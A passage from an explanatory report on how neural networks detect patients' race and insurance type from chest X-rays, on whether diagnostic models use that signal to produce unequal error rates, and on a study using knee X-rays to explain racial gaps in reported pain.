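Gichoya and colleagues next removed parts of the X-rays to find out which information the networks used. A low-pass filter keeps the large areas of light and dark in an image, and a high-pass filter keeps the edges and fine texture. The team applied each filter to the MIMIC-CXR images by different amounts and trained new networks on the filtered images. With low-pass filtering, the networks predicted race well until the images were very blurred. With high-pass filtering, they still predicted it well from images that the team's own radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

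*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the paper, divided most of the range into six narrow bands. A network that received only one band identified White patients with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87, or 0.75 for the finest band. Removing any one band left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91, and removing all six still left 0.82. The image therefore contains information about race many times over, and blocking one source of it has little effect.

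The researchers also cut each X-ray into nine squares and trained a separate network on each square. These are the AUROCs for identifying White patients:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A network trained with any single square blacked out scored 0.90 or 0.91. A single square on its own was almost as good as the whole image only in the top row, which shows the shoulders, the collarbones and the tops of the lungs. The published paper overstates this by saying it was true in most cases. The lettered markers that hospitals often put in the top corners can't be the main explanation for the top row's results, because the top centre square did just as well.

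Even images with very little detail contain a weak signal. Images of 160 by 160 pixels gave an AUROC above 0.95, and images of 4 by 4 pixels, which are 16 grey squares, still gave 0.63 to 0.66. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The network in the noise and blur tests had trained on clean images, so some of the drop may have come from the difference between the training and test images rather than from lost information.

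Together the tests rule out a single local cause, such as one bone or a printed marker, but they don't show whether the cause is in the patient or in how staff took the picture. A person's build affects the whole image, but so do the exposure and the software that adjusts contrast, and any of these could leave traces in every square. Gichoya and colleagues provided better evidence on this question by training networks on images from one type of machine or one hospital site. Those networks still predicted race well.

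### Brightness alone

If 16 grey squares carry some of the signal, overall brightness might carry some too. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, using 298,827 images from three academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, they kept only the percentage of pixels at each of 255 shades of grey. These percentages don't depend on where the pixels are, so the data contained no shapes. The best model separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77.

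The 0.77 comes from pooling all the collections and is probably too high as an estimate of how well brightness predicts race. Models of the same kind scored between 0.58 and 0.73 on individual collections. The three health centres together gave 0.66 and MIMIC-CXR gave 0.60, both lower than the pooled score. The likely reason is that the proportion of Black patients differed, at about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and about 40% of the others. Because of that difference, knowing only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would be enough to predict race with an AUROC of 0.63. If the brightness of an image helps to identify its source, part of the 0.77 reflects which hospital the image came from rather than anything about the patient.

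Burns and colleagues caution that brightness still depends on body build, and that it is not clear whether the earlier networks used these brightness counts at all. Comparing the AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.97 also does not show that brightness explains most of the result, because two sources of information can overlap, so their AUROCs do not add up. A reasonable reading is that brightness is enough for a modest prediction and that the networks must have found a lot more.

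### How staff take the picture

Brightness depends partly on the machine's settings, which operators have sometimes changed by race. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, guidelines in the first half of the twentieth century recommended more radiation when imaging Black patients, in some cases 60% more, based on false beliefs about skin and build. The practice seems to have mostly ended after hearings in the US Congress in 1968, so it can't explain recent images. Race could still be linked to the settings indirectly, for example if Black and White patients tend to have their X-rays in different wards.

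*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined how the way X-rays are taken affects AI recognition of race. According to *RadDiff* (2026), it found that factors in how staff take the images make patients of certain races look less abnormal, and that models can learn shortcuts from this. *RadDiff* describes a program that compares two sets of X-rays and puts the differences into words, which gives researchers a list of possible confounders to test.

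Lotter's result shows that acquisition affects race prediction, but an experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that acquisition doesn't account for most of it. They took images from a single model of machine, limited them to one tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures, and trained a network on the full images. It had an AUROC of 0.99 for race, the same as without the limits. The machine was a mobile one that staff wheel to the bedside, so most of the images were presumably taken there. Other aspects of acquisition could still differ, such as how staff position each patient, but differences in the machine and its main settings do not seem to be necessary for the signal.

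Positioning may be behind one of the differences that StylEx found in chest X-rays. Lang and colleagues report three attributes that changed the predicted probability that a patient was Black:

- More visible bones raised it.
- Larger upper lungs lowered it.
- Collarbones that sat higher relative to the tops of the lungs lowered it.

The expert panel considered the second and third to be likely confounders. Collarbones look higher in bedside X-rays, which are taken from front to back with the patient lying down, than in standard ones, which are taken from back to front. The panel expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays because they are hospitalized more often in the US. High collarbones should then have made the network more likely to predict that a patient was Black, but they made it less likely. The panel suggested that White patients happened to be over-represented among the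 bedside images in this dataset. It also considered curvature of the spine, but this did not explain the direction of the effect either, and the panel called for further investigation.

The link between the collarbone and bedside imaging is therefore a hypothesis, which the panel had to adjust after its first prediction failed. There is no AUROC for collarbone position alone, so nobody knows how much of the original result it explains. StylEx adds evidence that this network's output depends on the attribute, which neither Gichoya and colleagues' regressions nor the brightness counts could show.

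### Insurance type

Networks can partly predict a patient's type of health insurance, as well as race, from a chest X-ray. In the US, insurance is closely related to income. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained three kinds of network to predict insurance using only X-rays that showed no disease. The AUROC was about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert, so the signal is much weaker than the one for race.

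Age is an obvious possible explanation, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and networks can estimate age from a chest X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues had also reported an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting insurance five years earlier. Their heat maps highlighted joints and the edges of bones, and they suspected their network was using age.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict insurance from patients' recorded age, sex and race, and concluded that these were unlikely to be the source of the signal. They also trained a network on patients of a single racial group, and it could still predict insurance. Covering parts of the images showed that the signal was spread across the upper and middle chest. The researchers suggest that networks may be picking up traces of clinical environments, equipment or care pathways, and so "learning socioeconomic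 segregation itself".

The second check is good evidence that race is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't hold age and sex constant. The first check is less direct because an X-ray may show joint wear as well as approximate age, and people of the same age differ in how worn their joints are. Comparing the image with a recorded age doesn't separate wear from age.

Chen and colleagues mention equipment and place of care themselves, so these explanations are largely compatible with their reading. If poorer patients more often arrive through the emergency department and have their X-rays on a different machine, the network has learned something true about how the hospital treats people of different incomes, but nothing about their bodies. The phrase "social fingerprints", which Chen and colleagues also use, could describe differences in care or in bodies, and the distinction matters to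 anyone who has to act on the finding.

The insurance signal may come partly from where patients were treated. Burns and colleagues trained a network to tell emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients apart from their X-rays. It was right about 83% of the time, even when the images all came from one model of machine with fixed settings. Some of that accuracy may come from one group being much larger than the others. But if an X-ray shows which part of the hospital a patient was in, it could reveal something about insurance without containing any other trace of income.

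Researchers can separate these explanations by holding one thing constant at a time:

| Possible source of the insurance signal | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Age | AUROC falls towards 0.5 among patients of almost the same age |
| Equipment | AUROC falls when every image comes from one machine with the same settings |
| Place of care | AUROC falls when every patient comes from, say, the emergency department |
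| Lasting effects of poverty on the body | AUROC stays up in all three tests, and at hospitals where the network did not train |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, in which case the AUROC would fall a little in each test. Since it starts at only 0.70, the tests would need many patients to detect such small drops.

### Disclosing a signal that is only partly explained

Neural networks can predict self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.9, including X-rays from hospitals that were not in their training data. The signal is spread across the image. Body size, recorded diagnoses, age and sex explain little of it. Brightness and how the image was taken explain some of it, but most remains unexplained.

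The summary of *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* goes further, saying that the detection "is not due to proxies". The main text is more accurate, since it allows that a combination of features could be partly responsible. This matters because readers who learn that the obvious explanations have failed may conclude that the cause must be biological. Even the attribute of more visible bones doesn't establish a biological cause, since Lang and colleagues' panel noted that differences in bone density may come from environmental exposures the dataset did not record. A disclosure should therefore list the explanations researchers have tested, with the result for each, and those they haven't. It also needs a date, because the brightness study and Lotter's analysis changed the list within two years.

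The disclosure should also avoid claims about harm that the evidence doesn't support. Gichoya and colleagues write in their discussion that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. But they also say they did not establish any new disparities, and their experiments tested whether networks could detect race, not whether a diagnosis depended on it.

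Because the signal is spread throughout the image, cropping, blurring or filtering would not reliably remove race unless it also made the image useless for diagnosis. A supplier that promises a hospital an X-ray model "blind" to race should therefore have to show how it knows. Radiologists can't check by looking at the images if they can't see the signal. Gichoya and colleagues recommend measuring each model's performance by race, sex and age, and including self-reported race in image collections where possible so that others can do the same. Leaving race labels out of an archive offers limited privacy, since anyone with a trained network can estimate race from the images, and it prevents researchers from checking for unequal errors.

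The people who run such archives should tell patients and researchers about both signals, but in different terms. The race signal is strong enough to allow a good guess about many individuals. The insurance signal, with an AUROC of about 0.70, is too weak to establish any one person's insurance, though it could still affect a model's results across thousands of patients. The paper's title says that networks can "predict health insurance types", which is correct in the statistical sense, but a patient would probably take it to mean that the hospital's software can tell how they pay.

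## Whether diagnostic models use the race they can detect

A network trained to find disease in chest X-rays usually encodes the patient's race too, although nobody trained it to. It might then use race in its diagnoses. In MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, 38% of Black patients' X-rays are labelled "no finding", compared with 29% of White patients'. A network could reduce its training error by raising the probability of "no finding" when an image resembles those of Black patients. It would then be more likely to miss disease in a Black patient than in an equally ill White patient.

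### Missed illness and a suspected cause

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found unequal errors of this kind before anyone had tied them to race detection. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) tested classifiers on three large X-ray collections and a fourth that combined several sources. The classifiers labelled ill patients as healthy (underdiagnosis) more often in groups that already receive worse care, namely female, younger, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

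In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate differed by 12 percentage points between the best-off and worst-off combinations of race and sex. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, estimate that even if the classifier treated every group alike, chance would produce a difference of about 2 points for groups of that size, or nearer 4 after allowing for repeated X-rays of the same patients. The gap was therefore real, but its cause was unknown. The year after the gap was reported, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect race, which offered a possible mechanism.

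*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. The team trained thousands of models on MIMIC-CXR and used a probe to measure how strongly each one encoded these traits. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.82 for age in models that predict "no finding", where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

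The team concluded that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the models also differed in their training settings, and a setting that changes how a model encodes demographic information might separately change its error rates.

The same team tried several ways of correcting the models. One trains the network to remove information about the trait from its internal representation, using a second model that tries to predict the trait from that representation. Such methods worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. Ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best corrected models closed that gap with a similar AUROC. However, fairer models often gave less reliable probabilities, so a stated risk of 30% could correspond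 to different actual risks in different groups.

The corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. For 5 of 16 combinations of disease and trait, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and for 3 more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In another test, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often there, but in Boston its error rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for ill women. A supplier's statement that it has removed a bias therefore applies only to the hospitals where it checked.

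One result favours removing the encoded information. When the team chose models using only the Boston data, those that encoded the least about a trait were, on average, fairer at new hospitals than those with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston.

### How one threshold produces two error rates

A model can have different error rates for different groups even when it ranks patients equally well within each. Suppose a model's scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and it flags anyone who scores at least 1.0.

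| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the disease | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average score with the disease | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| Ill patients correctly flagged | 69.1% | 81.6% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A healthy person in group A is flagged only if they score at least one standard deviation above the average for healthy people in that group, and 15.9% do. In group B, 0.6 of a standard deviation is enough. The AUROC within each group depends only on the gap between the average scores of ill and healthy patients, which is 1.5 standard deviations in both groups. The difference between an ill patient's score and a healthy patient's score has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ 0.86, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

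Group B has more false alarms, and group A has more missed disease. Raising the threshold to 1.4 for group B alone would make both error rates equal across the groups, without retraining the model.

We can't tell from the example why group B scores 0.4 higher. Its members might be older, have other illnesses, or more often have their X-rays taken at the bedside. The model might also detect that a patient belongs to group B and add 0.4 to the score. That would be direct use of group membership, and the AUROC within each group would still be 0.86. Equal AUROCs show that the difference is in the level of the scores, but they don't rule out that the model uses race.

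### The same pattern in hundreds of models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether real models behave like the example. They built 133 models for X-rays, skin images and retinal images. Each one combined a frozen, publicly available network with a simple classifier trained on its output. The 117 chest X-ray models covered 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each had a single threshold, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a separate set of images. The researchers compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest results at each of the two hospitals that had recorded race:

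| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median difference expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

The false positive rate is the share of X-rays without a finding that the model wrongly flags as having it. In Boston, groups with lower false positive rates also tended to have more missed disease, as in the example. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model had a false positive rate of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but it caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. Racial differences in missed disease were not statistically significant in any model at either hospital. This may be because far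 fewer X-rays show a given finding than lack it, which makes such differences harder to detect.

The zeros in the table don't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In Boston, a difference in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.08 to count as significant, and the median difference was 0.06, so the tests could have missed a moderate disadvantage for a small group.

Pooling the data from Boston and Stanford changed the result, with 40 of the 117 models then showing a significant racial difference in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so the pooled comparison partly measured the difference between hospitals. A developer who publishes only pooled results could report a racial gap that exists at neither hospital.

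The team then built 299 more chest X-ray models. Thirteen of these used a network with random weights, which had not been trained on any images. All 13 had significant racial differences in false positive rate, with a median of 9 percentage points, about the same as in models built on trained networks. The racial differences changed little when the network was trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, or when mentions of race, sex and age were deleted from the reports that some networks learned from.

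A network therefore doesn't need to learn about race for the gap to appear. However, the classifier on top of the random network was trained on real diagnoses, and Glocker and colleagues had shown that random weights preserve some information about race, so the classifier could still have used race.

### Setting the threshold by type of X-ray

If the gap arises at the threshold, a different threshold might reduce it. Lotter tried this in 2024 as part of the work on how staff take X-rays. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter set one threshold for X-rays taken from front to back, as at the bedside, and another for those taken from back to front, and the racial difference in underdiagnosis shrank.

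A hospital could do the same without knowing anyone's race, since the X-ray's record usually includes the direction. Separate thresholds for each racial group would target the gap more directly, but they would require race data and would mean openly treating patients differently by race, which raises questions under discrimination law.

The type of X-ray probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only X-rays taken from the same direction at the same hospital, 102 of the 117 models still had significant racial differences in false positive rate. When they also compared only patients in the same age band, 88 models still did. They did not test new thresholds, so their results show where a remedy might work but don't establish that it does.

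### Making the groups comparable

Racial groups differ in ways that affect any accurate diagnosis. Black patients in the Stanford collection are five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients, and fewer of them have pleural effusion. To account for this, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set, allowing repeats, until the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rate. They did not change the model, so any change in the gap had to come from the mix of patients.

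For "no finding" at Stanford, the gap disappeared after resampling. The model had wrongly cleared 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients, and both figures were 20% afterward. For pleural effusion, the model still caught fewer cases in Black patients after resampling (72%, compared with 78% in White patients). Its AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), so changing the threshold alone would not fully remove the difference in performance.

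The team also tested models trained at one hospital on patients from the other. If a model had learned a link between race and disease specific to Boston, its errors at Stanford should have differed from those of a model trained at Stanford. The gaps were nearly the same, which again suggests that they come mostly from the patients tested. This check could not detect a link present at both hospitals.

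Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling also cannot correct faulty labels, and that someone would have to label the X-rays again. If doctors had systematically missed effusions in one group, the mistakes would be in both the training and test labels, and a model that repeated them would look accurate.

### Looking inside the model

Glocker and colleagues then inspected the internal representation directly, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. In an ordinary disease model, the main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones, and plots of the data showed no obvious pattern by race.

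For comparison, they trained a model to predict disease, sex and race together. Race was now plainly visible in the plots, but mostly along different directions from disease. The model was also no better at finding disease, as one might have expected if race were useful for the task. (Another possibility is that the ordinary model already had all the racial information it could use. The researchers think this unlikely, because a probe read race much less well from the ordinary model.)

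They found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but didn't rule it out. Plots can miss weak effects, and statistical tests showed that the model's scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black patients. The result also may not apply to other models. The group's follow-up, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), inspected a foundation model, a general-purpose network that others adapt to particular tasks. The foundation model's representation differed more by race and sex than that of a model trained only on the Stanford X-rays.

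### Shortcut testing

The experiments by Brown and colleagues on enlarged hearts and acne used a method they call shortcut testing, which works as follows:

1. The researchers give one network two output layers, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the trait, such as age.
2. During training, the errors of both layers lead to adjustments in the shared network. The researchers multiply the adjustments from the trait layer by a number of their choice. A positive number makes the network encode the trait more strongly, and a negative number makes it encode the trait less.
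3. They train many versions with different multipliers. A new probe measures how much each version encodes, and a separate calculation measures how unequal its errors are.
4. If errors become more unequal as encoding increases, the researchers conclude that the model is using the trait as a shortcut.

They first tried this with age and pleural effusion, training 125 versions. The versions that encoded age best could be used to predict it to within about 6 years, and those that encoded it worst did no better than guessing the average. In the original data, stronger encoding was weakly correlated with less equal errors (0.22). The team then removed some X-rays from the training data so that patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the two groups by age, there was no significant correlation. The test therefore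 found a strong shortcut only when the team had created the conditions for one.

These experiments also show that a hospital given only a probe result could not tell whether a model's error rates varied a little or a lot with patients' age. Among versions from which a probe could predict age to within about 9 years, error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the age-matched data and by 47% per decade in those trained on the skewed data.

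This fits with the correlations in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Within one task and dataset, models that encode race more strongly may well have less equal errors across racial groups. But a single probe result is weak evidence about any one model, because this relationship changes with the data.

In the model for enlarged hearts, the correlation between the encoding of race and unequal errors was 0.47. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the racial information wasn't improving diagnoses. This is the best evidence so far that a diagnostic model can use race in a harmful way, though it concerns one finding at one hospital. The test also detects only the presence of a shortcut, not its size. It requires race labels and dozens of training runs, so in practice only a developer could run it.

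### Erasing race from the representation

Concept erasure removes information about a trait from the finished representation. It takes less computation because it leaves the main network unchanged. The subtraction that Kim and colleagues used is a simple form of concept erasure, and removing race this way lowered the AUROC for X-ray findings by only 0.0015.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether removing race made the model fairer. The AUROC differed by 0.071 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values, and removing race reduced this gap only to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), which are correlated with race in these patients, widened the gap to 0.079. They conclude that the gap comes from differences between groups in the findings themselves and not from a direct path from race to diagnosis.

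That may be right, but both measurements have weaknesses. Each group's figure is an estimate, so the gap between the highest and lowest of four groups is above zero even when a model treats them all equally. Using X-rays from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median gap of 0.060 and calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046. Much of the gap that Kim and colleagues tried to close may therefore have been noise, which removing race could not reduce.

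A model could also be using race to decide whom to flag even if erasing that information barely changes its AUROC. In the example with groups A and B, if the groups are equal in size and have equal rates of disease, the AUROC for everyone together is 0.851. If the extra 0.4 came from detecting group B, erasing it would raise the AUROC by only 0.005, to 0.856, but would close an 11.5-point gap in false alarms. A removal test should therefore also report error rates at the threshold.

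Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, did measure errors at a threshold. They erased age, sex and race together from the representations of Stanford X-rays and trained new classifiers. The table gives the gap in underdiagnosis, in percentage points, for two networks:

| Groups compared | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 and 60 to 80 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
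| Black and White | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The age gap narrowed in both networks, while AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The result for race is inconclusive. The drop in the gap looks large for BiomedCLIP, but the margin of error included no change, and the gap changed little for RAD-DINO. The researchers repeated each measurement with only three random starting points, so even the margins are rough. As a side effect of erasure, BiomedCLIP underdiagnosed patients aged 80 and over slightly more often than those aged 60 to 80, whereas before it had underdiagnosed them slightly less often.

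The erasure was also incomplete, since a flexible probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.994. A supplier that says it has "removed" a trait should therefore say which kind of probe it used to check.

Askari and Golnari also tested a privacy risk called membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a patient's X-rays were in the training data. Erasure made no real difference. For the larger classifier on RAD-DINO, the attack's AUROC was 0.907 before and 0.913 after. Patients whose traits the network encoded more strongly were not more exposed. The classifier's design mattered far more. A simple linear classifier on the same network lowered the attack's AUROC to 0.694 and diagnosed just as well.

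Encoding race creates a privacy risk even if the model doesn't use race in its diagnoses, because anyone who obtains the model's internal representations can use a probe to estimate patients' race. Removing demographic information doesn't prevent this, so a developer needs to report the privacy risk separately from the risk that the model uses race in its diagnoses.

### Removing race from the image

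Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, altered the X-rays before the network received them. They trained disease models on Boston X-rays and tested them on Stanford ones:

| Change to the X-ray | AUROC for race (probe) | AUROC for disease | Racial difference in disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
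| Blank out everything beyond the lungs and a margin | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Adjust local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping, which reduced the encoding of race with almost no loss of accuracy. But on new X-rays from Boston, the probe detected race equally well with or without cropping, and the racial difference in disease AUROC rose slightly with cropping, from 0.033 to 0.035.

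The table's last column is a reason not to treat encoding as a measure of fairness. Blanking out the surroundings removed the most racial information but left the difference between groups unchanged, while the difference shrank slightly when the contrast was adjusted, which removed no racial information. Sutariya and Petersen present cropping as a way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they measured encoding and accuracy, not whether any of the models used race.

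### What a hospital learns from "this model encodes race"

A hospital that reads this sentence in a supplier's documents learns that someone could estimate patients' race from the model's internal representation and that the model could in principle use race, but not whether it does or whether any group receives worse diagnoses. The sentence would also be true of most other models, since a probe can detect race from a network that has never been trained on an X-ray. A supplier who reports a probe result should also give the result for such a network.

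Even a model that does not encode race can lead to unequal care. Groups can still differ in age, illness or the way staff take their X-rays, and a single threshold can turn those differences into unequal error rates.

The following tests would tell the hospital more:

| Test | Who can run it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Missed illness and false alarms by group, at the threshold in use | Hospital | Whether some patients fare worse here |
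| The same comparison within age bands and types of X-ray | Hospital | Whether the mix of patients or images explains the gap |
| AUROC by group | Hospital or developer | Whether a new threshold might be enough |
| Erasure or shortcut testing, with error rates at the threshold | Developer | Whether the model uses race |

The hospital should count patients, not X-rays, because several images of one person tend to produce the same error. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled patients' race labels at random, so that no real difference remained. Treating every X-ray as independent still produced a "significant" difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% when they counted patients. Small hospitals may have too few patients in some groups to detect anything but a very large gap, so they should report how large a gap they could have missed.

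It also makes sense to do this work in the order of the table. A hospital can measure missed illness without knowing how the model produces its scores, and can respond by changing the threshold, asking a radiologist to check more of the cleared X-rays, or withdrawing the model. If the gap comes from bedside imaging and not from race, the hospital will need a different fix, but it still has to tell its staff that the model misses more illness in one group of patients.

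## Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

An unexplained signal can also help patients whom medicine has served badly. A well-known example involves knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint's cartilage and bone break down. It affects about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists rate its severity from X-rays using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade.

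The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation, in which case psychological and social support should help. Or the knees might have damage that the grade doesn't capture, which would be a reason to offer physiotherapy, drugs or surgery. The second explanation is plausible partly because Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grading scale in the 1950s in white British populations.

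### Training on the patient's answer

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain the patient reported. Such networks are usually trained to reproduce the radiologist's grade, but a network trained that way would tend to miss whatever the grade misses. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the team's approach is unusual because every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

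The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a federally funded study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Participants filled in a questionnaire that scores pain in each knee from 0 (extreme) to 100 (none). The researchers trained the network on 25,049 records from 2,877 people, each record covering one knee at one visit, and tested it on 11,320 records from 1,295 other people.

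They then fitted an equation that predicts pain from a patient's group and the severity of the disease. Whatever gap remains between the groups is the part that severity does not explain. The table gives the gaps in points on the pain scale:

| Groups compared | Gap before adjustment | After adjusting for the grade | After adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
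| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade therefore explained 9% of the racial gap and the network's score explained 43%, with margins of error of 3–16% and 33–56%.

The network was much less impressive at predicting any one person's pain. Its score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. These figures are compatible with the 43% because most of the variation is among people in the same group and largely averages out when researchers compare groups.

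### Had the network learned to recognise race?

Networks can detect race in X-rays, so this one might have predicted more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees.

Pierson and colleagues checked whether race, income and education explained the link between the network's score and reported pain. Without adjusting for these factors, a one-point difference in the score went with a 0.94-point difference in pain. After adjusting, the difference was still 0.83 points. The network also predicted pain better than radiologists' grades did within every racial, income and education group.

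The network must therefore have learned something besides race, but the test doesn't show how much of the 43% depends on race. Suppose Black and white patients have equally damaged knees on average, but Black patients' pain scores are 10 points worse for reasons outside the knee. Suppose also that a network reads the damage accurately but recognises race and makes every Black patient's predicted score 4 points worse. It would pass the test, because its predictions would still track pain within each group. Adjusting for its score would shrink the gap from 10 points to 6, even though average knee damage is the same in both groups.

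Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence, although the researchers ran it to study the value of diverse training data. They trained one network on a set with no Black patients and five others on sets of the same size that included them. The first network could not learn directly that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. The other five averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade.

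Roughly half of the effect therefore remains when the network can't use the most direct racial shortcut. Pierson and colleagues attribute the other half to learning from a diverse group, which might let the network learn signs of damage that are more common in Black patients. But a racial shortcut would produce the same improvement. Removing race from the network's internal representation could help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

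### Is the pain in the knee?

According to the National Academies slides, if a network can predict pain from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that the share of pain a network can predict from an image is a minimum for the share that comes from the knee's structure.

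Their study is the closest thing to a replication of the network itself. It used about 53,000 knee X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative, and the network accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. The network flagged more than half of the 710 cases in which a patient reported substantial pain in a knee that radiologists had graded 0, but they do not report how many painless grade-0 knees it flagged. Across all grades, at a similar pain threshold, it flagged 62% of painful knees and 39% of the others. The study did not examine the racial gap, and it can't show that the signal exists in other patients.

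Two of the same researchers later gave a strong reason to doubt the argument. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays for the refried beans experiment, and also predicted who avoids beer, with an AUROC of 0.73. The earlier network's AUROC for extreme pain was only slightly higher, at 0.78. Avoiding beer is not a feature of the knee, so a similar AUROC for pain does not show that the pain signal is in the knee. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, the networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, and when the researchers blocked one shortcut, the network found another. The article also lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site among the confounders that such networks often use. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, by Koback, Hill and colleagues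 (2024), also warns that networks may use a shortcut when predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays.

Pierson and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They adjusted together for recruitment site, visit, age, sex, body-mass index, past injuries, smoking and drinking, and a one-point difference in the network's score was still associated with a 0.77-point difference in reported pain. They also trained networks on four of the study's five sites and tested them on the fifth. On average, the networks explained 31% of the racial gap in pain at the new site, while the radiologists' grade explained 7%. A shortcut specific to one site can't explain that result. However, all five sites belonged to one study, so a hospital with different machines and patients would be a harder test.

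The strongest evidence that the score reflects something in the joint comes from later visits. Among people with equal pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. Their Kellgren-Lawrence grades also tended to get worse. Recognising race or income might also help the network predict future pain, but it is harder to see how that would help it predict worsening grades.

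### What the signal might be

Pierson and colleagues could not say which features of the knee the network uses. Their example heat map highlights the joint space and the area around it, which is reassuring but could fit almost any kind of damage. The features radiologists already score, such as bony spurs and narrowing, account for 73% of the variation in the network's output. Adjusting for these features did not change the link between the network's score and pain, so the network was not just giving them different weights.

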